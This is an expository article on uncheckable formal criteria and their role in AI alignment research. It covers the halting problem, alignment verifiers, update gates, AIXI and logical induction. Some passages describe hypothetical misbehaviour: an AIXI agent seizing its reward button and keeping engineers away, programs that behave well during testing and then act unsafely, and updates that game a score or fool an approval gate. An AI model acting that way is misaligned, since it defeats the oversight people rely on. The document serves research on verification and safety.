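# Formal criteria that cannot be checked, and their use in AI alignment research

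## What formal criteria are and four ways they resist checking

A formal criterion, or desideratum, is a requirement on a system, stated precisely enough that it is a mathematical fact whether the system meets it. For example, "for every finite list of numbers, the program stops and returns the same numbers in ascending order" is a formal criterion, while "the program should sort well" is too vague to be one. Cryptographers write such criteria for ciphers, economists for auctions and software engineers for programs. Researchers in AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems act as their designers intend, also write them, for example to define exactly what it means for a system to let its operators shut it down.

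Many of these criteria can be stated exactly but are uncheckable, meaning that no available procedure can confirm, for an arbitrary system, that the system meets the criterion. Even the sorting criterion is uncheckable, for reasons known since the 1950s.

### Four questions about one criterion

People often conflate four questions about such criteria: whether the criterion is well defined, whether anything can satisfy it, whether someone can prove that one specially built system satisfies it, and whether someone can check if an arbitrary system does. A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next.

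A criterion can be well defined even if nothing satisfies it. One example is the requirement that a program read any other program and correctly answer whether that program will ever finish. This requirement is precise, but a short proof (below) shows that no program can meet it.

The gap between proving a property of one system and checking it for any system is easier to miss. Suppose a town will build one library on a long straight road. Each resident reports an address, a rule picks the site from the reports, and every resident wants the library close. The rule is truthful, or incentive compatible, if no resident can bring the library closer by reporting a false address. Take residents at kilometers 0, 5 and 10. A rule that averages the reports puts the library at 5, but the resident at 10 can claim to live at 25, which moves the library to 10, their real address. A rule that picks the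 middle report also chooses 5. If the resident at 10 reports any address above 5, the library stays at 5, and if they report one below 5, it moves farther away. The same reasoning works for any addresses, so it proves that the middle-report rule is truthful.

That proof does not help with checking a rule that someone else supplies. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, point out that checking an arbitrary rule for truthfulness would typically be extremely hard, and can even be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. They therefore allow only rules written as flowcharts that compare reported addresses two at a time and end in a weighted average of them. An algorithm can search every pair of endpoints in such a flowchart for a profitable lie, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of residents and the size of the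 flowchart. However, with *n* residents, a truthful flowchart of manageable size that makes no random choices can leave total travel worse than the best possible by a factor that grows like *n*/log *n*. Truthful flowcharts that make random choices can come arbitrarily close to the best possible total.

### Undecidable: will this program ever halt?

The halting problem is to find a procedure that takes any program and any input and correctly reports, in finite time, whether the program finishes on that input or runs forever. No such procedure exists. In *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, Hamkins and Nenu (2024) give the usual proof in a few lines.

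Suppose the procedure existed. We could then use it to write a program, *q*, that takes the text of a program *p* as its input. *q* runs the procedure to determine whether *p* would halt if given its own text. If the answer is yes, *q* enters an endless loop. If the answer is no, *q* halts. Now suppose *q* is given its own text. If *q* halts, the procedure must have answered yes, and so *q* loops. If *q* loops, the procedure must have answered no, and so *q* halts. Both cases are contradictory, so the procedure cannot exist.

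Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which textbooks usually credit with the result, contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, as Hamkins and Nenu show. Turing's machines run forever by design, and he proved the undecidability of related questions, such as whether a program will ever print a given symbol. Stephen Kleene gave the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis named the halting problem in his 1958 book. Hamkins and Nenu still think it is reasonable to give Turing qualified credit, since the printing question translates easily into the halting question and back.

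Undecidable questions about what programs compute are common. Henry Gordon Rice showed this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide any nontrivial property of what programs compute. A property is nontrivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

The proof shows that any such checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose a checker reads a program and infallibly reports whether it computes squares. To find out whether some program *a* halts on input *i*, we can write a new program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, and then returns *n*². This program computes squares if *a* halts on *i*, and otherwise never returns anything. We then give the text of *t* to the checker, without running *t*, and the result tells us whether *a* halts on *i*. Since no algorithm can determine this in every case, the checker cannot exist.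 The same argument applies to other tasks, such as sorting a list or computing a payroll.

The theorem applies to a program's behavior, not to properties of its text. Any text editor can check whether a program contains the word "if". The theorem also applies only to procedures that must work for every program, which matters a great deal in practice.

### What people can still prove about single programs

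The largest demonstration of this comes from the Busy Beaver game, which is about Turing machines. These are simple theoretical computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a table of rules, with one row for each state of the machine. S(*n*) is the largest number of steps that an *n*-state machine with two symbols can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. S is well defined but uncomputable. Anyone who could calculate it could determine whether an *n*-state machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps and checking whether it had stopped.

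Individual values of S can still be proved. In 1990 the computer scientist Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove S(5) to be 47,176,870. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved it. The online collaboration behind the paper, most of whose contributors had no academic post, determined whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. Since a universal method was impossible, they wrote many partial ones, each of which works for a large family of machines. None of these methods worked for the last thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters a repeating loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, too many to find the loop by running the machine. The proof assistant Coq, software that verifies every step of a proof, checked the whole argument.

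The problem is much harder with six states. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists the value as unsolved and explains that finding it requires settling whether a machine named Antihydra halts. That depends on a number puzzle resembling the Collatz problem, a notoriously hard question about repeating a simple arithmetic rule. Larger machines can encode famous conjectures. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 25-state machine that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false (it searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes) and a 744-state machine that does the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Any proof of the Riemann hypothesis would therefore also prove that the 744-state machine never halts, which no run of the machine, however long, could establish.

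A single case can still be impossible to prove. A 748-state machine searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no proof in ZF can establish the value of S(748) unless ZF is contradictory. So when a problem is undecidable in general, a particular case may have anything from an easy proof to no proof at all.

### Intractable, adversarial and hidden

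Real computers have finite memory, so the halting problem is technically decidable for them. A checker could follow a deterministic program until it either stopped or returned to an earlier configuration, after which it would repeat forever. But a machine with just a million two-state components has 2^1,000,000 configurations, a number about 300,000 digits long, so this method is hopeless in practice.

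A criterion is intractable if checking it would finish in principle but would take more computation than any real machine could perform. The standard example is perfect play in chess, which requires that a program never make a move that throws away a win or a draw. Because chess is finite, an exhaustive search of the kind Claude Shannon described in 1950 would settle whether the program complies, but the tree of possible games is far too large to search.

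Other criteria are hard to check because they cover every possible adversary or environment. An adversary here is an algorithm, limited only in its resources, that tries to make the system fail. For example, a pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits, and it meets its criterion if no feasible program can tell those bits from truly random ones. Testing the generator against any one program may take little compute, but the criterion also covers programs nobody has thought of yet, so a generator that passes a thousand statistical tests may still fail another.

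Other criteria depend on hidden facts. Suppose an auction must award a painting to the bidder who values it most. The result would be easy to check if the values were known, but only the bidders know them, and they may have reasons to misreport them. Brânzei and Procaccia note that a rule that is not truthful may maximize everyone's total benefit with respect to the wrong preferences.

Facts about a machine can also be hidden from an observer. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes on monitoring programs as they run, describes a system that sends the same signal at every step, whether or not an internal error has occurred. An observer of the signal can never detect an error in this system. If the system instead switches to a second signal right after an error, the observer can detect the error. If the second signal always follows an error after a delay with no upper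 limit, the observer will eventually learn of every error, but can't set a deadline for doing so.

The remedy depends on the obstacle. More computing power can help with chess, but it can't help detect an error that leaves no trace in the signal. A better sensor might reveal that error.

### What evidence can confirm and what it can refute

How far observation can settle a claim also depends on the claim's logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) distinguishes two ways evidence can settle a hypothesis. A hypothesis is confirmable if, whenever it is true, some finite set of observations eventually establishes it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, some finite set eventually rules it out. The table assumes an unlimited supply of possible observations.

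| Form of claim | Examples | Can finite data confirm it? | Can finite data refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal ("all", "never") | All ravens are black; the program never enters a bad state | No | Yes, with one counterexample |
| Existential ("some", "eventually") | Some raven is not black; the program halts | Yes, with one example | No |
| In the limit ("all but finitely many", "infinitely often") | All but finitely many swans are white; the server returns to idle infinitely often | No | No |

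No finite set of observations can settle the claim in the last row either way. If an observer has seen 100 white swans and 50 black ones, either the black swans or the white ones may be the finitely many exceptions. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) similarly points out that when an event must recur infinitely often in a program's run, no finite record shows whether it will. A monitor in Bollig's sense, which outputs "true", "false" or "?" during the run, would output "?" forever.

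Data can still be useful for claims in the limit. If either all but finitely many swans are white or all but finitely many are black, an observer can start with one guess and switch whenever more than 70 percent of the swans so far have the other color. The observer will eventually settle on the correct guess, but will never learn that this has happened.

Many requirements mix these forms. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives a new, computer-checked proof of the classic theorem that every requirement on an endless run is the combination of a safety property, which a finite observation can refute whenever it fails, and a liveness property, which no finite observation can refute. The sorting criterion splits in the same way. Its safety part is "never returns a wrongly ordered list", which one bad output refutes. Its liveness part is "always returns something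 in the end". An input on which the program runs forever would be a counterexample to the liveness part, but nobody could recognize it as one just by watching the run, because the program might still finish later.

The asymmetry changes little when the data are random. Any sequence of heads and tails is logically possible with any coin that can land both ways, so no sequence strictly disproves that a coin is fair. But Genin and Kelly show in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (2017) that a version of the asymmetry survives if we accept a small, fixed chance of error. Enough tosses will expose a biased coin, but no number of tosses will establish that the bias is exactly zero, because some smaller bias would always fit the data about as well.

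All of this applies to evidence from watching a system run. Reading the program can provide other evidence. For example, anyone who can read code can see that a one-line endless loop never halts, though nobody could confirm this by watching it. Large AI systems are much harder to understand this way, and their developers rely heavily on tests. The developers want to know that a system will never do certain things in any situation. Tests can catch violations, but no number of tests can establish this universal claim. How can a criterion guide engineering if nobody can tell whether it is met?

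## Whether undecidability makes an alignment criterion useless

A skeptic would argue that undecidability makes an exact definition of alignment useless in practice. Whether an AI system is aligned depends on what it does, and some programs are aligned while others are not. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide such a property for every program. The skeptic concludes that no procedure can certify that an AI system is aligned.

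### The impossibility results

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that a checker able to report correctly, for any program and input, whether running the program would harm humans would also solve the halting problem. The checker would have to judge a program that runs another program and does harm only if that other program finishes. The paper also assumes that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, could run any program, and concludes that no algorithm can reliably contain one. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes that Rice's theorem can settle such questions in general, but the 2021 proof does not need Rice's theorem.

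In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) gives two theorems about verifiers, procedures that label a system aligned or misaligned. An ideal verifier would be sound (it never certifies a misaligned system), complete (it never rejects an aligned one) and tractable (its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system). Agarwal argues that no verifier can be all three.

According to the theorem Agarwal calls the semantic barrier, no verifier that must handle a broad class of systems can be sound, complete and tractable. If the class includes Turing-complete systems, which can run any program given enough memory, verification is undecidable by Rice's theorem. If it includes only feedforward neural networks, which compute each output in a fixed number of layers, verification is NP-hard. No algorithm can then verify every network in polynomial time unless P = NP, which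 most computer scientists doubt. Agarwal notes that deployed language models fall under the NP-hard case because they read a limited amount of text at once and calculate with limited precision.

By the other theorem, the statistical barrier, a sound and tractable verifier cannot be complete. The theorem assumes that for any finite set of inputs, some aligned system and some misaligned system behave identically on all of them. A tractable verifier has time to test only finitely many inputs, so it must give two such systems the same verdict. A sound verifier has to reject the misaligned system, so it also rejects the aligned one and is therefore incomplete.

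Agarwal illustrates this with classifiers that take a number between 0 and 1 and output 1 if it is above some threshold. A classifier counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. Suppose a verifier tests the inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Every aligned classifier outputs 1 on all of them, but so does a misaligned classifier with a threshold of 0.06. A sound verifier, which never accepts a misaligned classifier, must therefore reject every aligned one too. More generally, for any *n* test inputs, there is an alignment cutoff at which a sound verifier wrongly rejects all aligned classifiers in a range of thresholds at least 1/(2(*n* + 1)) wide.

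However, the proof covers only verifiers that judge a system by its outputs. A verifier that can read the classifier's threshold needs no test inputs. Even an outside tester who knows that the cutoff is 0.05 can settle nearly every case by testing the classifier on 0.05. Real neural networks are much harder to read than a single threshold, but the theorem does not establish that.

The semantic barrier is a worst-case result, so it does not imply that any particular network is hard to verify. Agarwal trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 hidden units, to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. A fast, sound method that tracks the lowest and highest value each unit could take certified a region covering 49% of the square, but was inconclusive on regions covering 64% or more. A slower method could find the exact minimum output. The 32 units divide the plane along at most 32 lines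 into at most 529 regions. The output is linear within each region, so its lowest value in the square lies at a corner of some region. The experiment therefore shows the limits of one fast method on an easy problem.

More usefully, Agarwal describes what remains achievable. Exact solvers are sound and complete but can take exponential time. Fast methods can be sound if they cover only a limited set of inputs. Scores from benchmarks or models trained to predict human approval are fast to compute and apply to any system, but a misaligned system may pass. Agarwal recommends that every safety claim specify which property it gives up and which inputs it covers.

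### Can anyone specify harm completely?

These theorems assume that someone has defined alignment or harm. Young (2025) argues in *What is Harm?* that nobody can define harm completely. Let *O* be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let *S* be a specification. The entropy H(*O*) measures how uncertain the true classification is, and the mutual information I(*O*;*S*) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is that I(*O*;*S*) is always less than H(*O*), so some uncertainty about harm remains.

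The proof sketch depends on the claim that because harm is external to the specification, it must contain information that the specification lacks. This does not follow, since a written record can completely capture the position of the pieces on a chessboard even though the pieces are external to it. Standard information theory shows only that I(*O*;*S*) cannot exceed H(*O*). Young needs to show that the two can never be equal, but the sketch assumes this. Young acknowledges that others could challenge the assumptions about external reference.

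Young's main example is more persuasive than the theorem. A medical system told to minimize harm must choose between treating one severely injured patient and five moderately injured ones, and people disagree about which choice does less harm. Even an infinitely fast checker would not help, because the people writing the specification have not settled what it should require. This is a serious problem for a criterion like "never cause harm", but much less so for narrower criteria, such as a maximum dose for a drug.

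### Universal checkers and single programs

The skeptic's final step is also a mistake. Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but a developer needs to know only about the program they intend to run. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this point in its reply to Alfonseca and colleagues, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The reply gives the example of an easily predictable program, which prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes.

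More useful programs can be predictable too. Programmers routinely write loops that provably end, even though the halting problem is undecidable. For example, Euclid's method finds the largest number that divides two positive whole numbers *a* and *b*. Each pass of the loop replaces *a* with *b*, and *b* with the remainder of *a* divided by *b*. The loop stops when *b* reaches zero. A remainder is always smaller than the divisor, so *b* falls on every pass. Since *b* is a whole number and never negative, it must eventually reach zero, which proves that the loop ends for every input.

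Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that verification works for restricted classes of programs, but argue that a superintelligence could not belong to one because it must be able to run any program on inputs as complex as the world. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The ability to run any program also does not stop people from proving things about the system as a whole. Operating systems run whatever programs their users load, and, as CSER mentions, researchers have formally guaranteed that one is correctly implemented.

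### A small example

Suppose a controller for a patient's drug pump reads a sensor and sets a dose once a minute, and the criterion is that no dose ever exceeds 10 units. If the controller may contain any code and run for any length of time, this criterion is undecidable. The controller might give 5 units every minute while running another program in the background, and switch to 50 units if that program ever halts.

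Now suppose we restrict the design. The sensor reading has 8 bits, so it can take 256 values. The controller keeps only 4 bits of memory from one minute to the next, which allows 16 values. If it has not set a dose within 1,000 steps, a timer stops it and the pump gives nothing that minute. The controller's behavior in any minute then depends only on the reading and the memory, so there are 256 × 16 = 4,096 cases to check. Running them all takes at most about 4.1 million steps, which an ordinary computer can do in less than a second. If no case produces a dose above 10 units, the controller will never exceed the limit, however long it runs.

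This check does not scale, because every extra bit of input or memory doubles the number of cases. If the controller instead read a 100-character message, at 8 bits per character, there would be 2^800 possible messages, a number with 241 digits. But the designer could add a final instruction that replaces any dose above 10 units with 10. Anyone who reads that instruction can see, without checking any messages, that the controller meets the criterion for all of them.

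### Building systems from proved parts

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of design to AI in general. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI system, and propose building systems from a finite set of models and operations already proved aligned. Any finite combination of these would then be aligned too.

This proposal makes strong assumptions. It requires a computable judge, a function that correctly labels every output as aligned or not, and proofs that each basic model satisfies the judge and that each way of combining models preserves this. Such proofs are easy for halting, because a finite stack of network layers takes a fixed amount of time if each layer does. They are harder for alignment, because two parts that are harmless alone can do harm together. For example, it may be fine for one component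 to save private notes to a folder and for another to publish the folder's contents, but combining them would publish the private notes.

The design that Melo and colleagues describe mostly avoids this difficulty. A judge checks each output of a model, and if it rejects one, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. This works for any model that always halts, with no other proof about the model needed. However, the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

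They also point out that a language model that always halts may become part of a system that does not, as when an agent calls the model in a loop. They propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a fixed number of steps. The title of the journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), is true only in a narrow sense. As they concede in the 2024 version, halting makes alignment decidable but does not make a system aligned. It does not make checking practical either. The 2024 version treats 2^80 cases as a tractable limit, but a computer that checked a billion cases per second would need about 38 million years to get through that many. Halting is also not always necessary, since the pump's controller can run indefinitely as long as each minute's calculation ends.

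### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not remove the problem. Safety is decidable for one fixed finite system, though checking it may be intractable. But no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite configurations, and a system that rewrites itself might reach any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary system, whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. The paper concludes that only a system whose behavior has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

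That conclusion is too strong, because the proof assumes a rewriting process that turns at least one safe system into an unsafe one. A designer can choose a process that never does this. Suppose the pump's controller rewrites its dosing rule every night but cannot alter the final instruction, which caps the dose at 10 units. Its behavior may keep changing forever, but it will never give more than that.

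*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more careful conclusion about a similar question. It studies automatic gates that accept or reject proposed updates to an AI agent. No gate can accept all improvements and nothing else, because an update could run the gate on its own code, then perform badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. However, a gate can require a machine-checkable proof that each update is an improvement. Such a gate never accepts a bad update, but it rejects infinitely many good ones.

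### Weaker guarantees

The theorems rule out a universal checker, a procedure that always gives an answer and is right about every program. Developers can still design a system so that they can prove things about it, and they can look for weaker guarantees about other systems.

One option is to limit the claim to a fixed number of steps, *T*. Anyone can then check it by running the program for *T* steps. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves that no always-correct checker can be much faster than this on every program. The proof uses a self-referential argument like the one about update gates.

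Moser and colleagues describe how a time limit can also make a chain of harmful updates look like improvements. An agent might solve ten tasks correctly but too slowly for the time limit, so that it scores 0. Each update makes the agent fast enough on one more task but breaks its solution to another. After five updates, the score has risen to 5, while the number of tasks the agent can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. A gate based only on the score would accept every update. Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

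Another option is to rewrite the requirement so that a finite record can confirm it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of requiring a program to publish a signed statement before it acts. The new requirement is usually weaker than the original, so someone still has to judge whether it is strong enough.

Developers can also settle for statistical evidence. A system that fails on one input in a thousand would pass 3,000 randomly chosen tests only about 5% of the time. Passing them all is good evidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, provided that future inputs resemble the tests. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random. About 1.6% were unsafe, and running the programs for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one that the study identified. But these results provide little evidence about programs that someone writes to get past a test, because such a program could behave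 well for 128 steps and then do something unsafe.

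## Stating the problem for a machine with unlimited computing power

All of these guarantees start from a criterion that someone has already written down, but for many alignment problems nobody has written one yet. Researchers can use unbounded analysis at this earlier stage. Before looking for a practical solution, they ask what program would solve the problem if computing time and memory were unlimited. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, did the most to bring this method into alignment research.

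Faster computers won't help if nobody can describe such a program, because people don't yet know what the computer would have to calculate. Once somebody can describe one, the remaining task is to find a program that does nearly as well but needs less computing power.

### From Poe to Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a touring machine that appeared to play chess. Poe correctly argued that it must contain a human player. He also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position on the board.

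The exhaustive search in Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, doesn't require knowing what the opponent will do, because it considers every possible reply. The search starts with the positions in which the game is over and labels each one a win, a loss or a draw for White. Then it works backward. If White is to move and at least one move leads to a win, the current position is also a win. If every move leads to a loss, it is a loss. Otherwise it is a draw. The same reasoning, with the roles reversed, applies when Black is to move. A rule of chess ends any game that goes long enough without a capture or a pawn move, so the labels eventually reach the opening position. A program that always moves to the position with the best label plays perfectly.

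Shannon estimated that a machine checking one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. He therefore described an approximation that looks only a few moves ahead and judges the resulting positions by features such as the number of pieces on each side. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked broadly like this. In the 47 years between Shannon's proposal and Deep Blue's win, chips became faster and researchers developed new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program abandon a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it has already examined.

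Later programmers knew from Shannon's search exactly what they were approximating. Poe lacked the idea of a search, so a faster machine would not have helped him.

Chess is an easy case, however, because its rules define what counts as winning. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2003), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter points out that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are hard even to define well. He offers an agent called AIXI as a definition of the problem of AI as a whole.

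### AIXI

AIXI builds on a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. To predict the next bit in a sequence, Solomonoff's method considers every program whose output begins with the bits so far. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−length), with length measured in bits, and adds up the weights of the programs that output 0 next and of those that output 1. For example, if the sequence so far is 0101010101, a 10-bit program that alternates forever has 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit program that switches to all zeros after the tenth bit. These weights, known as the Solomonoff prior or universal prior, favor simple explanations but don't exclude any explanation that a program can express.

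Hutter extended this from predicting to acting. At each step *t*, an agent takes an action *a*ₜ and receives a percept *e*ₜ, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*ₜ. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, define the probability of a series of percepts, given the agent's actions, as

ξ(*e*₁…*e*ₜ | *a*₁…*a*ₜ) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum covers every program *p* that, when it receives these actions, produces an output beginning with these percepts. |*p*| is the program's length in bits. A policy, π, is a rule that chooses an action after every possible history. AIXI is the policy that maximizes expected reward:

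AIXI = arg max over π of E[γ₁*r*₁ + γ₂*r*₂ + γ₃*r*₃ + …]

E is the average over all possible futures, weighted by their probability under ξ. The γ's are fixed discount factors that keep the total finite.

For example, suppose an agent can press one of two buttons, and only two programs fit its history. In the 10-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. The 12-bit program reverses these rewards. The 10-bit program has four times the weight of the other, so the agent considers it 80% likely and presses the left button. If the reward is 0, the 10-bit program no longer fits the history, and the agent presses the right button from then on. AIXI does this with all possible programs at once, and it plans ahead, taking into account what it might learn from each action.

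AIXI is uncomputable. To calculate ξ exactly, we would need to know which programs eventually output the given percepts, which would mean solving the halting problem. We can run programs and add up the weights of those that output the percepts. As we run more programs for longer, the total rises toward ξ, but no algorithm can tell us in general how close it is.

Hutter therefore describes a computable version, AIXI*tl*. It considers only programs of at most *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per cycle, and Hutter argues that it outperforms every other agent with the same limits. However, its computation time grows like *t* · 2^*l*. Even for programs of only 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, 2^*l* has 302 digits.

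Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, built the first version of AIXI that real computers could run. It replaces the average over every program with an average over a large family of simple models, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. It also samples possible futures at random, concentrating on the promising ones, instead of examining them all. They report encouraging results on several tasks involving chance and hidden information. The approximation loses AIXI's universality, because an environment may follow a pattern that none of the simple models can express. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) changes the definition of the agent. Its agent, AIQI, directly predicts the total reward over the next *H* steps, rounded down to a multiple of 1/*M*, without modeling the environment.

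AIXI also gave people a precise example of a misaligned agent. If someone describes informally how a powerful AI might go wrong, a designer can always reply that they had something else in mind. AIXI is defined exactly, which rules out that reply. Suppose engineers reward an AIXI agent by pressing a button whenever it does useful work. The agent maximizes the signal from the button and does the work only as a means to that. If the agent could take control of the button, an accurate model of the world would predict the maximum reward from then on, unless the engineers took the button back. The agent would therefore have a reason to seize the button and keep the engineers away from it.

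Writing out AIXI's definition also showed that it does not specify how an agent should reason about changes to its own thinking. AIXI does its calculations outside the environment, which affects it only through percepts. A real AI runs on a computer inside the world, and its actions could alter or destroy that computer.

The definition does not require rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function, which assigns a value to the agent's entire history. To guarantee that an optimal policy exists, the paper requires this function to be continuous, which means roughly that events in the very distant future can change the value only slightly. For example, a discontinuous function could give an agent a utility of 1 − 1/*n* if it first presses a button on day *n*, and 0 if it never does. Waiting another day before pressing is always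 better, but never pressing gives 0, so there is no best policy.

### An optimality criterion that every agent meets

One argument for AIXI was a proof that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy earns at least as much in every environment and more in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this criterion, even one that always does nothing.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal, so that a rival policy gets at least as much reward in every environment and more in at least one. The two policies must differ, so there is some history after which they choose different actions. An environment can be built that first reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on if the agent acts as π would, and 0 at every step if it doesn't. A program can produce this environment, so it belongs to the class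 of environments being considered. But π gets more reward in it than the rival does, which contradicts the assumption. Pareto optimality is therefore an exact criterion, but every policy meets it, so proving that AIXI meets it does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

Leike and Hutter's other results concern the prior. There are many universal priors, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The choice matters little for prediction, where changing the language changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so a bad prior can stop an agent from ever finding out that it is wrong.

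Leike and Hutter construct such a prior, which they call dogmatic. They take any computable policy π and a small number ε, say 0.01, and define an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, but gives reward 0 forever once the agent deviates. The new prior mixes ν and ξ in the ratio 1 to ε, so the agent is about 99% sure that deviating from π will end all reward. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so nothing it sees can reduce this confidence. Since rewards are at most 1, the agent expects less than 0.01 from deviating, so it follows π as long as it expects π to earn more than that. The language behind this prior need not look very strange, since it can run any program from the original language with seven extra bits.

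A dogmatic prior can make AIXI perform badly. Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and a policy π predicts only every third bit correctly. An AIXI agent that is dogmatic about π will average 1/3 per bit, while random guessing would average 1/2. The same problem affects Legg-Hutter intelligence, a proposed measure that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. By this measure, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if its prior differs from the one used in the test. An agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the test's prior is chosen to suit it.

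This also weakens the example of the engineers' button, because an AIXI agent with a suitable dogmatic prior would never touch it. Anyone who predicts that AIXI would seize the button therefore has to assume something about its prior.

Weak asymptotic optimality is the only optimality criterion Leike and Hutter review that is both achievable and nontrivial. It requires the agent's average shortfall from the best policy to shrink toward zero over time. AIXI does not meet it, but an agent that explores more can. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), which builds on AIXI to study several agents learning together, mentions Thompson sampling as one way to explore more. In Thompson sampling, the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. But Leike and Hutter doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good goal. To meet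 it, an agent may have to try things it knows are probably very dangerous. An agent can also meet it by entering a trap it can never leave, because even the best policy earns little from then on.

AIXI nevertheless remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as the upper bound on Legg-Hutter intelligence and acknowledges that both are uncomputable. It adds that brute-force approximations would need very rapidly growing computing power for steady gains in intelligence. The upper bound also depends on the choice of programming language, because of the dogmatic priors.

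### Logical induction

AIXI never has to guess the result of a calculation, but real reasoners constantly have to. Ordinary probability theory offers them little help. Under its rules, if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so it follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without having calculated it.

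*Logical Induction*, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at MIRI (2016), proposes a criterion for reasoners who have not yet worked everything out. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow process proves more theorems every day. Traders are programs that see the prices and decide what to buy and sell.

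Each day, we value a trader's holdings in every situation that the theorems proved so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if its losses in these situations never exceed some fixed amount but its gains have no upper limit. Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents. A trader that buys a share every day will gain 50 cents a day once the proof appears. The logical induction criterion is that no trader running in polynomial time can exploit the market. A market that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

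The digits of pi illustrate what this requires. Suppose that each day the market must price a new claim that some very distant digit is a 7, and that nobody can calculate this digit until much later. If the price is always 15 cents, a trader can sell one share, wait until someone has calculated the digit, and then sell a share in the newest claim. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, then after 1,000 sales the trader will have received $150 and paid out about $100. Its profit will keep growing, and its risk is limited because it has only one open bet at a time. If the price were always 5 cents, the trader could buy shares instead, spending $50 on 1,000 of them and receiving about $100. The prices of new claims in a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents. Once someone calculates a digit, the price of the claim about it moves toward $0 or $1.

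This assumes that no efficient method can predict the digits. If a fast program could identify some of the claims as more likely than others, another trader would use it to make money, and a logical inductor's prices would have to reflect the pattern.

Sentences can refer to the market itself, as in "The price of this sentence is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and buyers profit; otherwise it is false and sellers profit. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would profit at any price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only traders whose orders change continuously with the prices. To go from buying to selling, such a trader must pass through a price at which it does neither.

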